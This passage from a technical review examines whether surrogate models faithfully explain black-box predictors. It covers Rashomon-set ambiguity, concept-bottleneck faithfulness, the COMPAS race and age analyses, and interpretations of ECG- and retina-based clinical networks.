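$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{I}\left[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)\right]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single version disagrees with the copy. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one version disagrees with it.

The medical tasks used chest X-rays, breast ultrasound images and optical coherence tomography, which scans the layers of the retina. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, fidelity stayed close to 96 percent at every setting and with both copying methods, and discrepancy was below 4.4 percent. But ambiguity rose from about 30 percent at the lightest setting to more than 70 percent at the heaviest.

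These figures are compatible because different versions disagree about different patients. If 18 versions each changed their answers on four of 100 X-rays, with no overlap between versions, discrepancy would be 4 percent and ambiguity 72 percent. The high ambiguity is less alarming than it looks because an X-ray counts as ambiguous even if only one version in 5,000 gives a different answer, and sampling more versions can raise the figure but never lower it.

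On the retinal scans, one copying method had a fidelity of about 92 percent at the lighter settings, where ambiguity was already 73 to 79 percent. The breast ultrasound copies had a fidelity of only about 81 percent, so their disagreements are weaker evidence of what happens when a surrogate fits well. Three tasks based on US census data gave similar results. On two of them, versions of the copy also differed in how equally they treated Black and White people.

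The experiment gives a practical example of the mathematical point that many different surrogates can match a network on a finite set of cases. However, it measures differences in the copies' predictions, not in the inputs they use. Two copies could disagree about a few borderline patients while relying on the same features, or agree about every patient while relying on different ones. Baltz and colleagues leave open whether the explanations agree.

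### Concepts taken from a network's activations

One way to explain an image network in terms of named measures is to look for those measures in its activations. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model converts the activations into scores for concepts such as "red" or "striped", then uses a small classifier to predict the answer from the scores alone. Even if the predictions are accurate, the named concepts do not necessarily explain them.

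Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that this conclusion does not follow. They replaced the concepts with meaningless random mixtures of the activations. On a standard dataset of everyday images in 100 classes, several methods did only marginally better with real concepts than with the same number of random mixtures.

Random mixtures work because they preserve the information in the activations. Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the "concepts" are $2a_1+a_2=7$ and $a_1-a_2=2$. Anyone can solve the equations to get $a_1=3$ and $a_2=1$. In general, let the activations $a$ vary in only $m$ independent directions, which form the columns of a matrix $U$, and let $P$ be a random matrix that produces at least $m$ scores $c=Pa$. Then

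$$a=U(PU)^{\dagger}c$$

where $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. The classifier can recover the original activations and make the same predictions as the network, whatever names someone has given to the scores.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, using artificial pictures of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They compared the trained classifier with a fixed one that applied the correct rule, for example that a red striped square belongs to the class of red striped squares. If the concept scores are right, the fixed classifier should also do well. With 36 classes, guessing would be right about 3 percent of the time.

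| How the concepts were learned | Accuracy of concept scores | Accuracy of trained classifier | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on the same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels on very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from the vision model CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the vision model DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
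| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case because it had learned to use whatever information the scores contained. Its accuracy therefore did not show whether the scores represented the concepts. The 85 percent in the last row is also misleading. The detector often missed concepts that were present, but a detector can be right most of the time by reporting that a concept is absent.

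Random errors in the labels did little harm, but the errors of the vision models did a lot. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the label that a concept received for picture $x$, $c^*(x)$ the true label and $f_j(x)$ the $j$-th activation. For standard methods of fitting, the errors leave the learned concept correct if, for every activation,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x)\right)f_j(x)\right]=0$$

Random errors satisfy this because they are unrelated to anything in the picture. They average out here because they are in the quantity that the analyst is trying to predict. In the noisy cuff example, random error caused substitution because it was in a variable used to predict the network's output.

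Systematic errors do not average out. Suppose software labels retinal photographs with vessel width but underestimates it when the image is hazy, and hazy images are more common in old people. A concept learned from these labels will respond partly to haze, so its scores will partly reflect age.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose checking how strongly the label errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO did best on this measure, with the lowest average correlation of the three vision models (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but its concepts did by far the worst with the correct rule. The measure is a poor guide on its own because the differences in correlation are tiny and it doesn't account for the size of the errors. It also requires true labels, which analysts who resort to automatic labels rarely have.

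Their other check needs no true labels for the new pictures. They train a separate classifier to tell the pictures used to learn the concepts from the pictures on which the network will work. The more easily it tells them apart, the less the concepts should be trusted. This measure correlated at more than 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy, though only across four sets of artificial pictures.

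In this experiment, unlike the bail and fairwashing experiments, nobody tried to produce a misleading explanation. The researchers tried eight ways of learning the concepts, including those that used two further sets of training pictures, and in five of them the correct rule was at most 85 percent accurate. This is direct evidence that ordinary methods can attach the wrong names to what a network computes. The results don't show how often that happens in hospitals, because the researchers chose several of the conditions to expose the problem and the pictures contained simple shapes.

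## The COMPAS dispute over age, criminal history and race

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret, so outsiders have had to fit surrogates to the scores to work out what affects them. Several groups did this with the same records from Broward County, Florida, and came to different conclusions about race. Nobody outside the company can check these conclusions against a known answer, as researchers could in the experiments with planted cues.

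### ProPublica's regression

Northpointe calculates the scores from 137 questions, which the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions, as ProPublica, the news organisation that began the dispute, reported in 2016. A formula turns the answers into a raw score, which the company converts to a scale from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

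ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. It estimates the probability $p$ that a defendant scores medium or high rather than low:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.526+0.477\,(\text{Black})+0.269\,(\text{priors})+1.308\,(\text{under 25})-1.356\,(\text{over 45})+\cdots$$

The terms left out here cover sex, other racial groups, whether the charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The weight on being Black is about seven times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

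ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for other variables. That figure applies only to a man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. His probability of a medium or high score is 17.9 percent if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is Black. If he is under 25 and has three priors, the same equation gives 64 and 74 percent, a relative increase of 16 percent.

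ProPublica said in its news story that its regression had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later crimes, age and gender. The regression is a global surrogate, but later crimes are an odd predictor, since COMPAS cannot have used a crime that had not yet happened. Including them makes sense for testing whether people who went on to behave alike had received similar scores, but less sense for identifying which inputs the score uses.

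### The age curve

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that ProPublica represented age badly, so the large weight the regression gives race does not show that COMPAS depends on race. They do not dispute the weight itself. In a 2018 preprint of the paper, Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on slightly different data and got a weight of 0.521 for race.

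Northpointe's documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales, each summarising a group of questions. Being older lowers the score. Rudin and colleagues assumed that the subscales can only raise it. If someone has the lowest value on every subscale and was first arrested at their current age, their score should then depend only on age. Such people should form the lower edge of a plot of raw score against age.

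If the documentation were right, that edge would be a straight line, but it was curved. For the general recidivism score, Rudin and colleagues fitted

$$f_{\text{age}}(a)=\begin{cases}-0.056a-0.181 & a\le 33.27\\-0.033a-0.961 & 33.27<a<49.82\\-0.021a-1.534 & a\ge 49.82\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is age in years. An extra year therefore lowers the score by more than twice as much at 25 as at 60.

Using the lower edge gets around missing data because the unrecorded subscales add nothing to the scores of people on the edge, so they can't distort the curve even if they are correlated with age. But the method works only if such people exist at most ages, and Rudin and colleagues could not check this for the subscales on work, education and substance abuse, for which they had no data. They did find that several people of the same age often had exactly the same score on the edge, as expected if such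 people exist. The curve also hardly changed when they sampled at most 150 people of each age, so the larger number of young defendants does not seem to have produced it.

ProPublica's regression sorted defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. (The preprint wrongly called this a linear age term, and the published paper corrected it.) The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white ones. Both ages are in the middle band, so the regression treats them as the same, but the fitted curve does not:

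$$f_{\text{age}}(27)-f_{\text{age}}(33)=0.056\times6\approx0.34$$

If every Black defendant were 27, every white defendant were 33, and the raw score depended only on age, a linear regression of the raw score on race and ProPublica's age bands would give race a weight of 0.34. Real ages vary far more, so the example shows how the error could arise but not how large it was.

### Models with and without race

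Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. They used four kinds of model, and the table gives the typical error (root mean square) of each.

| Model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violent score, without race | Violent score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
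| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

For every model that used race, they found one without it that was almost as accurate. They hypothesize that, among defendants with the same age and criminal history, the score has "at most weak dependence on race", and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify this.

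Adding race did reduce the error in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 3 percent. This sounds negligible, but a small change in error can conceal a noticeable weight. In a linear regression, adding a predictor that is unrelated to the others reduces the mean squared error by its squared weight times its variance. About half the defendants in ProPublica's sample were Black, which gives a variance of 0.25, so the implied weight for the general score is roughly

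$$b\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.573^2-0.562^2}{0.25}}\approx0.22$$

This difference is as large as the one four years of age makes for a defendant under 33. The estimate is crude because it treats race as having only two categories, and any correlation between race and the other predictors would make the implied weight larger. "Weak" fairly describes how much race adds to the fit, but a difference this large could still move someone from low to medium risk.

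The comparison also doesn't show how much of ProPublica's result came from the age bands. A more direct test would be to replace the bands in ProPublica's regression with the fitted curve and see how far the weight on race falls.

Criminal history was surprisingly bad at predicting the remainder. Rudin and colleagues suggest that much of the remainder may come from the missing subscales, or that some scores were wrong. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible score for violence, which would be hard to explain if the correct record had gone into the formula. If an incorrect record was used, a surrogate fitted to the correct one would be explaining a score calculated from different inputs.

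### Distill-and-Compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, fitted one model to a risk score and another of the same kind to what people actually did. Both models are sums of curves, one for each input, with optional terms for pairs of inputs:

$$g(y)=h_0+\sum_i h_i(x_i)+\sum_{i\ne j}h_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $g$ converts the prediction to a suitable scale. The curve for age can take almost any shape. An analyst can subtract one model's curve from the other's to see where the risk score is too high given the outcomes.

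They first tried the method on scores with known inputs. One formula for deciding whether a person stopped by New York police was carrying a weapon gave three features weights of 3, 1 and 1. The surrogate recovered those weights and gave every other feature zero. They also tested a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 features, and the police said they used eight of them. The surrogate gave no importance to the other eight, including race and sex, even though these helped to predict the real outcomes. Surrogates can therefore avoid substitution in real, correlated data when they have all the inputs the score uses.

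The COMPAS surrogate and the model of actual reoffending showed closely similar effects for the number of prior offences. But the surrogate assigned more risk to Black defendants and less to white defendants than the model of reoffending did. It also overstated women's risk and understated men's. Since this surrogate had a flexible age curve, ProPublica's broad age bands can't fully explain the apparent effect of race.

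Rudin and colleagues think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right form of model but were missing too many inputs for the result to be valid. If age is correlated with unrecorded answers, the surrogate will use age to compensate for them, and it could use race in the same way. The two teams disagree about age. Tan and colleagues' surrogate gives 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while Rudin and colleagues' curve from the lower edge is highest at the youngest ages. Only 3 percent of the sample was between 18 and 20, so neither result is very reliable for these defendants.

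Tan and colleagues' results support the complaint about missing inputs. Their surrogate's typical error was 2.0 points on the 10-point scale, which would be an R-squared of only about 0.51 if scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10. A random forest did no better, so the form of the surrogate was probably not the problem. The number of people was probably not the problem either, since training on another 3,000 reduced the error only to 1.98.

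They also devised a test for missing inputs. If COMPAS uses an unrecorded answer that helps to predict reoffending, the surrogate and the outcome model should both make larger errors for the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied. The test doesn't require access to the formula, but it can't detect a missing input that affects the score without helping to predict reoffending.

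### How much surrogates could rely on race

Fisher and colleagues considered many surrogates at once, using a flexible class of regressions that allows for curves and interactions. They calculated the most and the least a surrogate could rely on race and sex while still predicting COMPAS scores relatively well. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score.

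This claim is weaker than saying that race-related information has no influence, but it is easier to defend. Missing inputs increase a surrogate's error both before and after a variable is scrambled. This pushes model reliance, the ratio of the two errors, towards 1, so every variable looks less important than it would in a surrogate that fitted well. Comparing race with other inputs is therefore more informative than looking at the ratio for race alone. Evidence that inputs are missing also makes it harder to accept their assumption that some well-fitting surrogate relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

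### Disparity without race as an input

ProPublica had good reason to include race in its regression even though COMPAS does not ask about it, because a score can disadvantage Black defendants through questions about work or education if the answers differ by race. Tan and colleagues include race in their surrogates for this reason. They argue that removing race from a model spreads any bias across the correlated inputs, where it is harder to find. A weight on race in the surrogate can reveal a disparity that a list of the score's inputs would not.

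On this reading, ProPublica's regression is evidence that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants in the same age band with the same number of priors and the same later record. That difference could come entirely from age differences within the bands and from unrecorded answers, so the regression does not support the claim that it "isolated the effect of race."

ProPublica's best-known finding compares error rates by race and does not depend on the regression. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had been rated low. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Rudin and colleagues respond that a rule that flags everyone aged 24 or under also produces more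 false alarms for Black defendants, though the gap is smaller than for COMPAS. This offers a partial explanation for the disparity.

### Lessons for clinical networks

The problem with age bands applies directly to medicine, where researchers often group patients by age. Suppose a network's risk estimate rises by 1 percentage point with each year of age and does not depend on blood pressure. An analyst fits a surrogate that records age only as "50 to 70", along with systolic pressure. Within this band, ages are spread evenly, pressure has a standard deviation of 16 mmHg, and the correlation between them is 0.4. Evenly spread ages have a standard deviation of 5.77 years, so least squares gives pressure a weight of

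$$\frac{0.4\times5.77}{16}\approx0.14$$

percentage points per mmHg. A patient whose pressure is 20 mmHg higher appears to get almost 3 points of extra risk because of it. If the women in the band were older than the men, sex would acquire a weight in the same way. Entering age in years would fix this example, and a flexible age curve would also handle a network whose response to age is not a straight line.

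The problem of missing inputs also arises, most clearly, in networks that analyze ECGs or retinal photographs. Sex is not an input to such a network, just as race is not an input to COMPAS, but other information may reveal it. If the surrogate puts weight on sex, the network may in fact score men and women differently, but the weight does not show that the network estimates anyone's sex.

The lower-edge method is unlikely to be much use with a neural network. It relies on each input contributing separately to the score, and on knowing which inputs can only raise it. In a network, the effect of age may depend on cholesterol, and high blood pressure may raise the risk for one patient and lower it for another. But a hospital that has the network can run it again with a different age, which none of these researchers could do with COMPAS.

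## Surrogates fitted to heart and retina networks

Researchers often explain a heart or retina network by comparing its outputs with measures clinicians already know, such as the length of an ECG interval. Whether the comparison can rule out substitution depends on which measures they include and what they hold fixed.

### Mimic learning in intensive care

In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015), Che, Purushotham and colleagues fitted surrogates to several networks that predicted which of 398 patients in a children's intensive care unit would die within 60 days. Each patient's record had 27 fixed entries, such as demographics and admission diagnosis, and 21 measures taken daily for the first four days on a ventilator. Each surrogate, which they called a mimic, was a set of up to 100 small gradient-boosted trees.

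One of the networks, an LSTM (a design for sequential data), predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.773, and its mimic reached 0.767. Trees of the same kind trained directly on the deaths reached 0.723. These AUCs measure how well each model predicted patient outcomes, but Che and colleagues did not report how closely the mimic's outputs matched the network's. Two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, so the similar AUCs don't establish fidelity.

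The LSTM offered an unusual chance to check for substitution because it received only the daily measures, while its mimic also received the fixed entries. Any weight the mimic gave to demographics or admission diagnosis would therefore have to be substitution. The mimic's four most important inputs were all daily measures, which is reassuring, but they held only about a fifth of the total importance, and Che and colleagues did not report how much went to the fixed entries. Removing the fixed entries barely changed the mimic's AUC for predicting deaths, so they added little or no accuracy, but the mimic could still have used them when they were available.

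The daily measures were also closely related to one another. They included mean airway pressure, the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled air, and the oxygenation index, which doctors calculate from the other two:

$$\text{oxygenation index}=100\times\frac{\text{mean airway pressure}}{\text{oxygen ratio}}$$

A mimic could use the index in place of its components, or the reverse, and lose little fidelity. The mimic of one network ranked the index first, and the mimic of another ranked airway pressure first. We can't tell whether the two networks worked differently or the trees split on different but nearly interchangeable inputs.

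*Demystifying the Black Box* (2022), a review of models for neurological intensive care, lists mimic learning among the interpretable techniques applied to critical-care data. Some researchers now do without a network. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (2026), they trained boosted trees directly on patients' outcomes, reached an AUC of 0.803 from routine vital signs, and ran SHAP on the trees. This approach removes the risk that a surrogate will misrepresent a network, but SHAP still has to divide credit between correlated inputs.

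### ECG age and the P wave

Che and colleagues' networks received named measures. ECG networks receive only voltages, but these contain a good deal of information about age and sex. In *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms*, the age estimates were off by 8.4 years on average and had a correlation of 0.78 with real age, and a similar network identified sex correctly for 87 percent of people. The researchers' network for blood type did no better than chance.

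Pavluk, Theurl and colleagues (2025), in *AI-ECG-derived biological age as a predictor of mortality*, tried to explain a network that estimates age. Its developers had trained it on data from about 1.56 million patients. Pavluk and colleagues ran it on ECGs from 48,950 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, without giving it the patients' age, sex or medical history. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with real age.

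Pavluk and colleagues correlated the network's estimates with standard ECG measures. Some of the strongest correlations were with the duration of the P wave (the small bump that appears as the heart's upper chambers activate), the PQ interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the main spike), and the QTc interval (the time the lower chambers take to activate and recover, corrected for heart rate). They also made saliency maps for 20,000 ECGs, showing how much the estimate would change if the voltage at each point changed slightly. The network was most sensitive to changes in the P wave and the nearly flat stretches on either side. They concluded that the P wave had the most influence on the estimates, and suggested that electrical conduction in the upper chambers is a sensitive marker of ageing.

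The correlations are weak support for this. Because the network estimates age fairly well, any ECG measure that changes with age will correlate with its output, including measures that the network ignores. Pavluk and colleagues also correlated the ECG measures with the gap between estimated and real age, which might seem to remove the effect of age. It does not, because the network tends to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. Let $r$ be the correlation between estimated and real age, and let $s_E$, $s_A$ and $s_G$ be the standard deviations of estimated age, real age and the gap. The correlation between the gap and real age is then

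$$\frac{r\,s_E-s_A}{s_G}=\frac{0.72\times16.0-16.7}{12.2}\approx-0.43$$

An ECG measure that merely rises with age would therefore tend to correlate negatively with the gap, even if the network did not use it.

A simple correction exists. Wilsgaard, Rosamond and colleagues (2025), in *A New Biomarker of Aging Derived From Electrocardiograms Improves Risk Prediction*, fitted a straight line that predicted the gap from real age, and subtracted it:

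$$\text{corrected gap}=\text{gap}-\left(b_0+b_1\times\text{real age}\right)$$

The corrected gap is not correlated with age. Wilsgaard and colleagues used it to predict heart attacks and strokes in Tromsø, not to explain the network. If Pavluk and colleagues had correlated their ECG measures with a corrected gap, they would have removed most of the influence of real age. They would still have had trouble separating the PQ interval from the duration of the P wave, because the interval includes the wave.

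The saliency maps are better evidence of reliance, because they show how the network responds when one voltage changes and the rest of the tracing stays the same. But sensitivity per millivolt is a poor measure of overall influence when some waves are much larger than others. Suppose raising the P wave by a millivolt adds 20 years to the estimate, and raising the main spike by a millivolt adds 5. If P waves typically differ between patients by 0.05 millivolts and main spikes by 0.4, the P wave shifts the estimate by 1 year and the spike by 2. The spike would have the lower saliency but explain more of the difference in estimates between patients.

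The maps also don't identify which named measure the network uses. They show sensitivity to small changes in voltage, so a network can be sensitive at the P wave without measuring how long the wave lasts. The maps and the correlations agree only in part. QTc and the heights of the main spike and T wave correlated strongly with estimated age, although the network was less sensitive in those parts of the tracing. An analyst with only the correlations could easily have named QTc as a main input.

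Pavluk and colleagues also fitted a small surrogate, a regression of estimated age on real age and the number of other illnesses. Each illness added 0.97 years to the estimate. They reported no R-squared. They also had no data on drugs such as beta blockers, which alter the ECG and which patients with more illnesses are more likely to take, so some of the apparent effect of illness could be due to treatment.

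They also found that the correlation between estimated and real age fell to 0.30 in patients with more than eight illnesses, and suggested that disease increasingly influences the estimates. That may be true, but these patients are probably mostly old, and a narrower range of ages by itself lowers a correlation. If their ages were half as spread out as those of the whole sample and the network behaved the same way, the correlation would fall from 0.72 to about 0.46.

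Pavluk and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are approximations that may not faithfully represent how the network works. They can reasonably claim that the network responds to voltages around the P wave, but to support their claim about conduction, they would need to change the wave's duration without changing its height or the rest of the tracing.

Downes, Cavarra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Predicts Myocardial Infarction Incidence From Multiple ECG Features*, had a similar difficulty with a network that detects heart attacks. They trained it on ECGs from 2,043 heart attack patients and 2,050 healthy people, and a heat map pointed to the main spike. They then showed that the spike lasted longer in the patients, but this would be true even if the network ignored the spike's duration. Their summary does not mention age or sex, which may also have differed between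 the groups. Comparing the network with a second one, trained on only the ST segment (the part of the tracing doctors usually check for a heart attack), was more informative. The second network had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the full tracing, so the rest of the tracing probably contains useful information, though this doesn't show which feature supplies it.

### Heartbeats compressed into a few numbers

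An analyst can have a second network summarise the tracing instead of choosing named measures in advance. Liang, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases*, did this for three networks that predict leaks in the mitral, aortic and tricuspid valves. They trained the valve networks on data from patients in Shanghai and explained them using data from patients in Boston.

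They first reduced each ECG to a median beat, which combines its heartbeats into one typical beat. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a beat into a short list of numbers, called latent features, and redraws the beat from them. The surrogate was a linear regression that predicted a valve network's risk score from the latent features $z_1,\dots,z_k$:

$$g=\beta_0+\beta_1z_1+\cdots+\beta_kz_k$$

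Liang and colleagues picked the three features with the largest t-values (the weight divided by its standard error). To see what each feature represented, they varied it and had the autoencoder redraw the beat. A broad main spike, as seen when conduction to the left side of the heart is blocked, was important for all three valves. The shape of the P wave was important for the mitral and tricuspid valves but not the aortic valve.

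A regression on the autoencoder's latent features has advantages over a regression on named measures. The features come from the tracing, so the surrogate can represent shapes that nobody has named. The usual training method for this kind of autoencoder also discourages correlation between the features, which makes the regression weights more stable. However, a single feature can alter several parts of the beat at once, and someone still has to look at the redrawn beats and decide what to call the change.

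The article gives no R-squared for the regression, and a large t-value is not a substitute for one. With one ECG from each of the 34,214 Boston patients, a feature that accounted for 1 percent of the variation in the risk score would have a t-value of about 19. The three chosen features could therefore be highly significant and still leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

The surrogate also lacks timing information that the valve networks had. They received ten seconds of ECG, which show whether the heartbeat is regular, while a median beat doesn't show the time between beats. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm without normal P waves, is associated with mitral and tricuspid leaks. If a valve network relied on irregular timing, the surrogate could represent it only through missing or small P waves. It would then give the P wave weight that belongs to the rhythm, just as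 a surrogate without blood pressure gives weight to age.

This regression also left out age and sex. Liang and colleagues adjusted for age, age squared and sex in a separate analysis, which correlated the risk scores with measurements from heart ultrasound scans. Higher risk scores for the mitral valve were associated with a larger left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers. They concluded that the networks make their predictions by detecting early changes in the heart's chambers.

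The adjustment rules out one explanation, that the correlations arise only because older patients, or patients of one sex, have both higher scores and larger chambers. It does not show that the network ignores age. Suppose a network outputs nothing but the age that a heart appears to be from its ECG:

$$f=\text{real age}+\text{gap}$$

If a network only estimates age, and people with larger atria tend to have hearts that look old for their age, the gap between estimated and real age is correlated with atrial size. Adjusting for real age leaves this gap in the output, so the adjusted analysis would still link the network to the atrium. A test of reliance would have to change the network's own estimate of age, which holding patients' recorded age fixed in a statistical analysis of the outputs does not do.

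The same limit applies when researchers adjust for age and then study outcomes, as Wilsgaard and colleagues did with heart attacks and strokes. *Retinal AI risk stratification and cardiovascular event yield across QRISK3 categories* (2026) compared event rates between patients whom a retinal system had rated high risk and other patients in the same category of a standard British risk score. Both analyses can show that a network's output adds to what doctors already know about a patient's risk, but neither identifies what the network uses to produce that output.

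### Sending a prediction through named risk factors

Researchers often explain retinal networks with heat maps. In *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* (2025), maps for a network that predicts cardiovascular events in people with type 2 diabetes highlighted the optic disc, the macula and the blood vessels, which are most of the main structures in the photograph. Poplin and colleagues' maps had highlighted the vessels for predictions of both age and blood pressure. Such maps cannot show whether the network uses signs of age or signs of disease.

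Some networks also receive risk factors from the patient's record. *Prediction of cardiovascular markers and diseases using retinal fundus images* reviewed 24 studies from 2018 to 2023, nine of which included clinical risk factors in the prediction. When age is one of them, an analyst can change the age entry and run the network again. But the photograph still reveals the patient's approximate age, so a small change in the output doesn't prove that age matters little.

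Qian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Is cardiovascular risk profiling from UK Biobank retinal images*, built the explanation into the network instead. Its first stage estimates ten risk factors from the photograph: age, sex, smoking, body mass index, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, long-term blood sugar, two kinds of cholesterol, and triglycerides. Its second stage uses only those ten estimates to predict the risk of a major cardiovascular event within five years. With $x$ for the photograph, $\hat c_j(x)$ for the estimate of the $j$-th factor and $h$ for the second stage,

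$$\text{risk}(x)=h\left(\hat c_1(x),\hat c_2(x),\dots,\hat c_{10}(x)\right)$$

This differs from fitting a surrogate afterwards because the prediction is computed from the ten numbers. An analyst can lower only the blood pressure estimate, run the second stage and see exactly how the predicted risk changes. Qian and colleagues also trained the first stage separately and froze its weights before training the second, so training on cardiovascular events could not turn the cholesterol estimate into some other predictor of those events.

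In a test set of 10,474 people, the two-stage network had an AUC of 0.738. Qian and colleagues also trained a single-stage network modelled on Poplin and colleagues', which had an AUC of 0.662. A network that used the ten measured factors instead of estimates of them reached 0.763. This suggests that researchers can get named factors without giving up accuracy, although only 327 people in the training data had an event, which may have put the single-stage network at a disadvantage.

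The uncertainty is now in the first stage, because an estimate labelled "systolic pressure" may not measure pressure. Qian and colleagues designed a shared layer to improve the estimates by using correlations among the risk factors. This helps average accuracy, but it also lets the network infer one factor from signs of another.

In an extreme case, suppose the photograph reveals a patient's age exactly and contains no other information about blood pressure. Training the first stage to minimise squared error, as Qian and colleagues did for pressure, would teach it to output the average pressure for the patient's age. Let ages average 55 with a standard deviation of 10, and pressures average 130 with a standard deviation of 20, with a correlation of 0.4 and a straight-line relation. For an 80-year-old the estimate is

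$$130+0.4\times20\times\frac{80-55}{10}=150$$

An 80-year-old whose actual blood pressure is 112 gets the same estimate as one whose blood pressure is 180. The second stage may then attribute a high risk to hypertension in someone who does not have it. Qian and colleagues hope to use the estimates to recommend lifestyle changes, so this mistake could affect treatment.

The real first stage probably falls between this case and a true measurement of pressure. An analyst can compare each estimate with the patient's actual measurement, which is a clear advantage over a surrogate with unnamed inputs. But average accuracy is not enough to judge the estimates. The first stage was right about smoking for 89.8 percent of people, but only about a tenth of UK Biobank participants were current smokers when they joined, so if the label means current smoking, calling everyone a non-smoker would do about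 as well. For blood pressure, the important test is whether the estimate follows pressure or age in patients whose pressure is unusual for their age.

In *Retinal photographs to predict life's essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification*, Zhao, Yong and colleagues (2026) trained a retinal network to predict Life's Essential 8, an American score of heart health based on diet, exercise, smoking, sleep, weight, cholesterol, blood sugar and blood pressure. The score does not include age or sex. If the network estimates a low score partly because a retina looks old, a reader will attribute the effect of age to poor health habits or measurements.

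### What studies report about fidelity

In *A Robustness-Oriented Quantum–Classical Hybrid Machine Learning Pipeline for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Zorlu and Colak (2026) describe their surrogate more fully than the heart researchers describe theirs. Their classifier was a simulated quantum model rather than a neural network, and it labelled breast samples malignant or benign from measurements of cell nuclei. They fitted gradient-boosted trees to its labels and ran SHAP on the trees. They warn that the SHAP scores can be biased where the trees' decision boundary differs from the classifier's.

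On 171 test samples, the trees gave the same label as the classifier 97.1 percent of the time. The correlation between the two models' probabilities was 0.906, but R-squared was only 0.269, a mismatch that the agreement rate alone would have hidden. Correlation can be high when R-squared is low because correlation ignores differences of scale. If a classifier gives two patients probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and a surrogate gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the labels agree and the correlation is 1, but R-squared is 0.

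Zorlu and Colak reasonably interpret their SHAP scores as describing the classifier's overall pattern, not individual predictions. However, their warning covers only errors that make the surrogate's outputs differ from the classifier's. The radius, perimeter and area of a nucleus are so closely related that the surrogate's trees could match every label while using a different measurement from the classifier. Radius ranked first for the surrogate, which is poor evidence that the classifier relied on radius more than on perimeter, but better evidence that nucleus size matters in some form.

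Four of the studies described here fitted a surrogate or regression to a model's outputs. The table shows which checks they reported.

| Study | Fidelity to the model | More than one kind of surrogate | Discordant patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | No, only accuracy on outcomes | Yes, boosted trees and single trees | No |
| Pavluk and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Liang and colleagues | No | No | No |
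| Zorlu and Colak | Yes | No | No |

Only one of the four studies reported fidelity, and none examined discordant patients or reported a weight for sex. Che and colleagues fitted two kinds of surrogate but compared how well they predicted outcomes, not whether they used the same inputs. Four studies are too few to show how common these omissions are in the field, and three of them had aims other than testing a method of explanation.

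Pavluk and colleagues came closest to studying discordant patients. They separated people whose age the network overestimated or underestimated by at least eight years, and compared the groups' ECG measures and death rates. But the mismatch in these patients is between the network's output and their actual age, not between two inputs the network might use. To separate the PQ interval from other signs of ageing, they would need to look at old patients with short intervals and young patients with long ones, and see whether the age estimates followed the interval or the other signs.

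## Experiments that change the patients, the images or the network

Researchers can test directly what a network relies on by changing which patients they train or test it on, editing the images, or altering its internal activations, and then checking whether its predictions change. This is better evidence than a surrogate fitted to ordinary patients, but correlated variables can still mislead the researchers.

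### Training on one sex at a time

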